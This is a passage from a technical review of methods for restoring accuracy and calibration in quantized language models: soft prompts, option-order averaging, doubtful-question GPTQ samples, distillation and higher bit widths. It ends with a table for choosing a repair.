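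Unlike rescaling, soft prompts can change the model's answers. Mistral's accuracy on the two training benchmarks rose by an average of 7 points, although it fell slightly in one of the four cases. On MMLU, which wasn't part of the training data, the accuracy of the bitsandbytes version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 66.7% to 64.9%, with a drop of 4.9 points in computer science. The paper doesn't report calibration on MMLU, so the improvement in calibration may not carry over to other kinds of question. Zhong and colleagues also didn't tune the original models, which might have improved as much.

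### Does perplexity limit calibration error?

Zhong and colleagues justify their training with a theorem that UBCE can never exceed what they call perplexity, which their formula defines as the sum of −log p over the tokens of the correct answer. (Perplexity usually means the exponential of the average of those terms.) If the theorem held, training a model to predict correct answers would also force its calibration error down.

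The claim doesn't hold as stated. A model could assign the correct answer's text a probability of 1, which makes the sum zero, and still output a confidence of only 50% that the answer is right. Its UBCE would then be 0.5.

The proof in their appendix instead shows that UBCE can't exceed the binary cross-entropy of the confidence score, which averages −ln c over right answers and −ln(1 − c) over wrong ones. The bound holds because 1 − c is never larger than −ln c. This result is relevant if the training loss applies to the model's judgment of whether an answer is right, as a diagram in the paper suggests.

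Even this bound is loose. Take a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7:

| Measure | Value |
| --- | --- |
| ECE | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.21 |
| UBCE | 0.42 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 0.61 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, but the bound allows a calibration error of up to 0.61. The bound is even looser for confident mistakes, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and UBCE can't exceed 1.

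A better argument for this kind of training is that, for any group of answers with the same chance of being right, binary cross-entropy is lowest when confidence equals that chance. Minimizing it therefore directly rewards calibrated confidence, whether or not it bounds anything. The measured improvements are stronger evidence for the method than the theorem is.

### Averaging over option orders

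A quantized model may favor the option in a particular position. Khan and colleagues correct for this by asking each question four times. They shift the options by one place each time, so each option appears once as A, B, C and D, then average each option's four probabilities.

One of their questions asks what would be most useful at home during a power failure. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B answered A in all four orders of the options, so it chose flashlights and batteries only when they were listed first. But when the probabilities were averaged over the four orders, flashlights and batteries had 0.38 and the next option had 0.24. Each option had been listed as A once, so the preference for A canceled out.

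The table compares one order with the average of four:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B, original | 49.4% → 54.8% | 0.182 → 0.032 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| 0.6B, 4-bit | 35.1% → 47.8% | 0.332 → 0.087 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| 0.6B, 3-bit | 25.4% → 26.0% | 0.514 → 0.054 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| 1.7B, original | 67.4% → 71.2% | 0.240 → 0.084 | 0.78 → 0.80 |
| 1.7B, 4-bit | 61.8% → 66.8% | 0.284 → 0.086 | 0.75 → 0.78 |

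At 4 bits, averaging improved accuracy, calibration and discrimination in both models. It also improved the originals, so its benefit isn't specific to quantization. When both the originals and the 4-bit copies used averaging, the copies were still less accurate and had slightly worse discrimination.

The low ECE at 3 bits is misleading. The smaller model's average confidence fell to 31%, close to its accuracy of 26%, but its answers were still close to random guesses. Averaging helps only if the quantized model retains some knowledge of the right answer.

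Averaging also changes how confidence relates to accuracy. In the 4-bit 0.6B model, average confidence fell from 68% to 39%, which is below the model's accuracy after averaging, so a threshold chosen for single answers would reject far too many answers. Khan and colleagues tested how well the averaged scores rank answers, but not how well they work with a threshold.

The main drawback of averaging over the four orders is that it takes three extra passes through the model for each question. One pass of the 4-bit model reads about 27% as many bytes of weights as a pass of the original, so four passes read 106%. Two passes at 6 bits read 78%, and they were more accurate than four passes at 4 bits for both models (53.6% against 47.8%, and 70.6% against 66.8%). If the system processes the four orders together, it reads the weights only once, which makes averaging much less demanding.

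The evidence comes from two small models quantized with round-to-nearest. Larger models, or models quantized with a better method, may have a weaker position preference. *Cross-Precision Transfer, Non-Local Context, and Capacity-Readout Boundaries of Scale Calibration* (2026) recommends testing quantized models for a fixed preference among options, using the same prompt format as in deployment, and checking how often their decisions match the original model's. The extra passes have less to correct in a model without such a preference.

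### Choosing doubtful questions for the quantization sample

With GPTQ, a team can try to prevent the damage by choosing a better quantization sample. Yang and colleagues reason that the sample should include questions on which the original model is nearly undecided, since small errors change those answers first. They give each candidate question a doubt score:

b = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the original model's probabilities for its top two options. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 give a doubt score of 0.98, and 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.10. The method then works as follows:

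1. Collect candidate questions. Yang and colleagues took 512 from the ARC-Challenge training data and 512 from SQuAD2's, half of the latter unanswerable.
2. Run the original model on them and compute each doubt score.
3. Take the most doubtful questions until they fill a chosen share of the sample. Their main version has 128 texts, of which 75%, or 96, are doubtful questions.
4. Attach the original model's top answer or answers to each of these questions.
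5. Fill the rest of the sample with Wikipedia text or random quiz questions.
6. Run GPTQ as usual.

The quantized model is the same size and runs at the same speed as any other GPTQ model. The method doesn't need correct answers, although balancing the SQuAD2 candidates requires knowing which are answerable.

On SQuAD2, the 75% mixture preserved the original models' decisions about answerability best. The table shows how much the ingredients mattered, averaged over eight models:

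| Quantization sample | Agreement with the original | Change in answerable share, in points | JSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WikiText | 74% | 22.7 | 0.039 |
| Random quiz questions | 83% | 13.5 | 0.023 |
| 0% doubtful questions | 81% | 16.0 | 0.022 |
| 25% doubtful | 81% | 16.4 | 0.021 |
| 50% doubtful | 81% | 16.0 | 0.026 |
| 75% doubtful | 85% | 10.0 | 0.016 |
| 100% doubtful | 81% | 16.6 | 0.022 |
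| Least doubtful questions | 82% | 15.3 | 0.020 |

Switching from WikiText to random quiz questions produced most of the gain. It cut the change in the answerable share by 9 points, and the 75% mixture cut it by about 4 more.

The evidence that doubt itself matters is weaker. Results barely changed as the share of doubtful questions rose from 0% to 50%, improved sharply at 75% and fell back at 100%. A sample of the least doubtful questions did about as well as the 50% mixture. Yang and colleagues suggest that the sample needs some ordinary text for stability, which could explain the drop at 100%. But they built the samples with one random seed, so the improvement at 75% may also have been due to chance.

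The 75% mixture keeps its advantage when Llama-3.2-1B, the small model that distorted the earlier averages, is excluded. Across the other seven models, it moved the answerable share by only 0.9 points. The 0%, 50% and 100% mixtures must have moved the share in those seven models by an average of about 4 points or more, even if the share for Llama-3.2-1B moved by the maximum of 100. Using more texts didn't improve agreement. With 50% doubtful questions, agreement was 82% with 64 texts, 81% with 128 and 82% with 256.

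The 75% mixture did worse on the six benchmarks without unanswerable questions. Its answers matched the original model's 82% of the time, compared with 83% for the 50% mixture and 84% for random questions in the test format. NF4, which needs no sample, reached 86% and had the lowest JSD. For ordinary multiple-choice questions, there is little reason to prefer a sample of doubtful questions.

With AWQ, the advantage partly reversed. On SQuAD2, the doubtful sample still gave slightly higher agreement (85.5% against 84.8% for WikiText), but WikiText gave higher accuracy (64.7% against 63.0%) and a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25). The doubtful sample did better on ARC-Challenge, and WikiText did better on TruthfulQA. These small differences fit the earlier finding that AWQ depends less on its sample.

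### Retraining the quantized model, or keeping more bits

If rounding has changed too many answers, a team can train the quantized model to imitate the original. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to several models in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA. Training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities at each token.

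An experiment with a 49-billion-weight Llama model compared training the quantized copy to imitate the original with ordinary training on the text itself, using about 300 million tokens. On held-out text, the average loss was 0.408 for the original, 0.408 after ordinary training and 0.416 after imitation. By that measure, ordinary training had restored the model completely. But its probabilities still differed noticeably from the original's, with a KL divergence of 0.311, compared with 0.004 after imitation.

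This is the closest any of these repairs came to matching an original model's probabilities, though on text similar to the training data. Xin and colleagues don't report calibration or the effect on thresholds, and a low average difference could hide large shifts on a few questions. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Output Matching* that a copy can match the original's outputs while its internal workings drift, and that this drift is associated with weaker reasoning and coding. A team should therefore test the retrained model on tasks unlike its training text.

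This repair takes far more compute than the others. Training took between 300 million and 6 billion tokens for each of five models, with the original model running alongside to supply its probabilities.

Using 8 bits instead of 4 is simpler. It roughly doubles the memory for the weights, but answers and confidence change much less, at least when the method rounds only the weights. It also helps with free-text answers, where averaging over option orders isn't possible. For multiple-choice questions, even a smaller increase in bits may be more efficient than extra passes. Khan and colleagues estimate that averaging over four option orders at 4 bits is as accurate as a single pass at about 5.5 bits. That single pass would read 1.4 times as many bytes of weights as one 4-bit pass, while the four orders read four times as many. They interpolated the 5.5-bit figure because they didn't test 5 bits.

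### Choosing a repair

The table assumes that a team has run both models on the same questions and knows the correct answers to some of them.

| What the comparison finds | What to try | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence is too high or too low, but error at each answer rate matches the original's | A new threshold, or temperature or Platt scaling if the score itself must be accurate | Fit it on the quantized model's answers, separately for each task |
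| Confidence stays above 0.5 while accuracy is below 50% | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling can't fix this for a single score |
| Other software needs the original's probabilities | A temperature fitted to the original's outputs | Changed answers stay changed, and calibration may get worse |
| Error is higher than the original's at every answer rate | More bits or another quantization method | Rescaling a single score can't help |
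| The model favors one option position | Averaging over option orders | Four passes per question, and the old threshold no longer applies |
| A GPTQ model judges too many or too few questions answerable | A new quantization sample with task-like questions, many of them doubtful | Other tasks may get slightly worse |
| The model judges its own answers poorly, and labeled examples are available | Platt scaling first, then soft-prompt tuning | Tuning can change answers on other tasks |
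| Many answers changed, and the model must stay at 4 bits | Training it to imitate the original | Hundreds of millions of tokens or more |
| Accuracy is close to guessing | More bits | A low ECE after averaging or rescaling means little |
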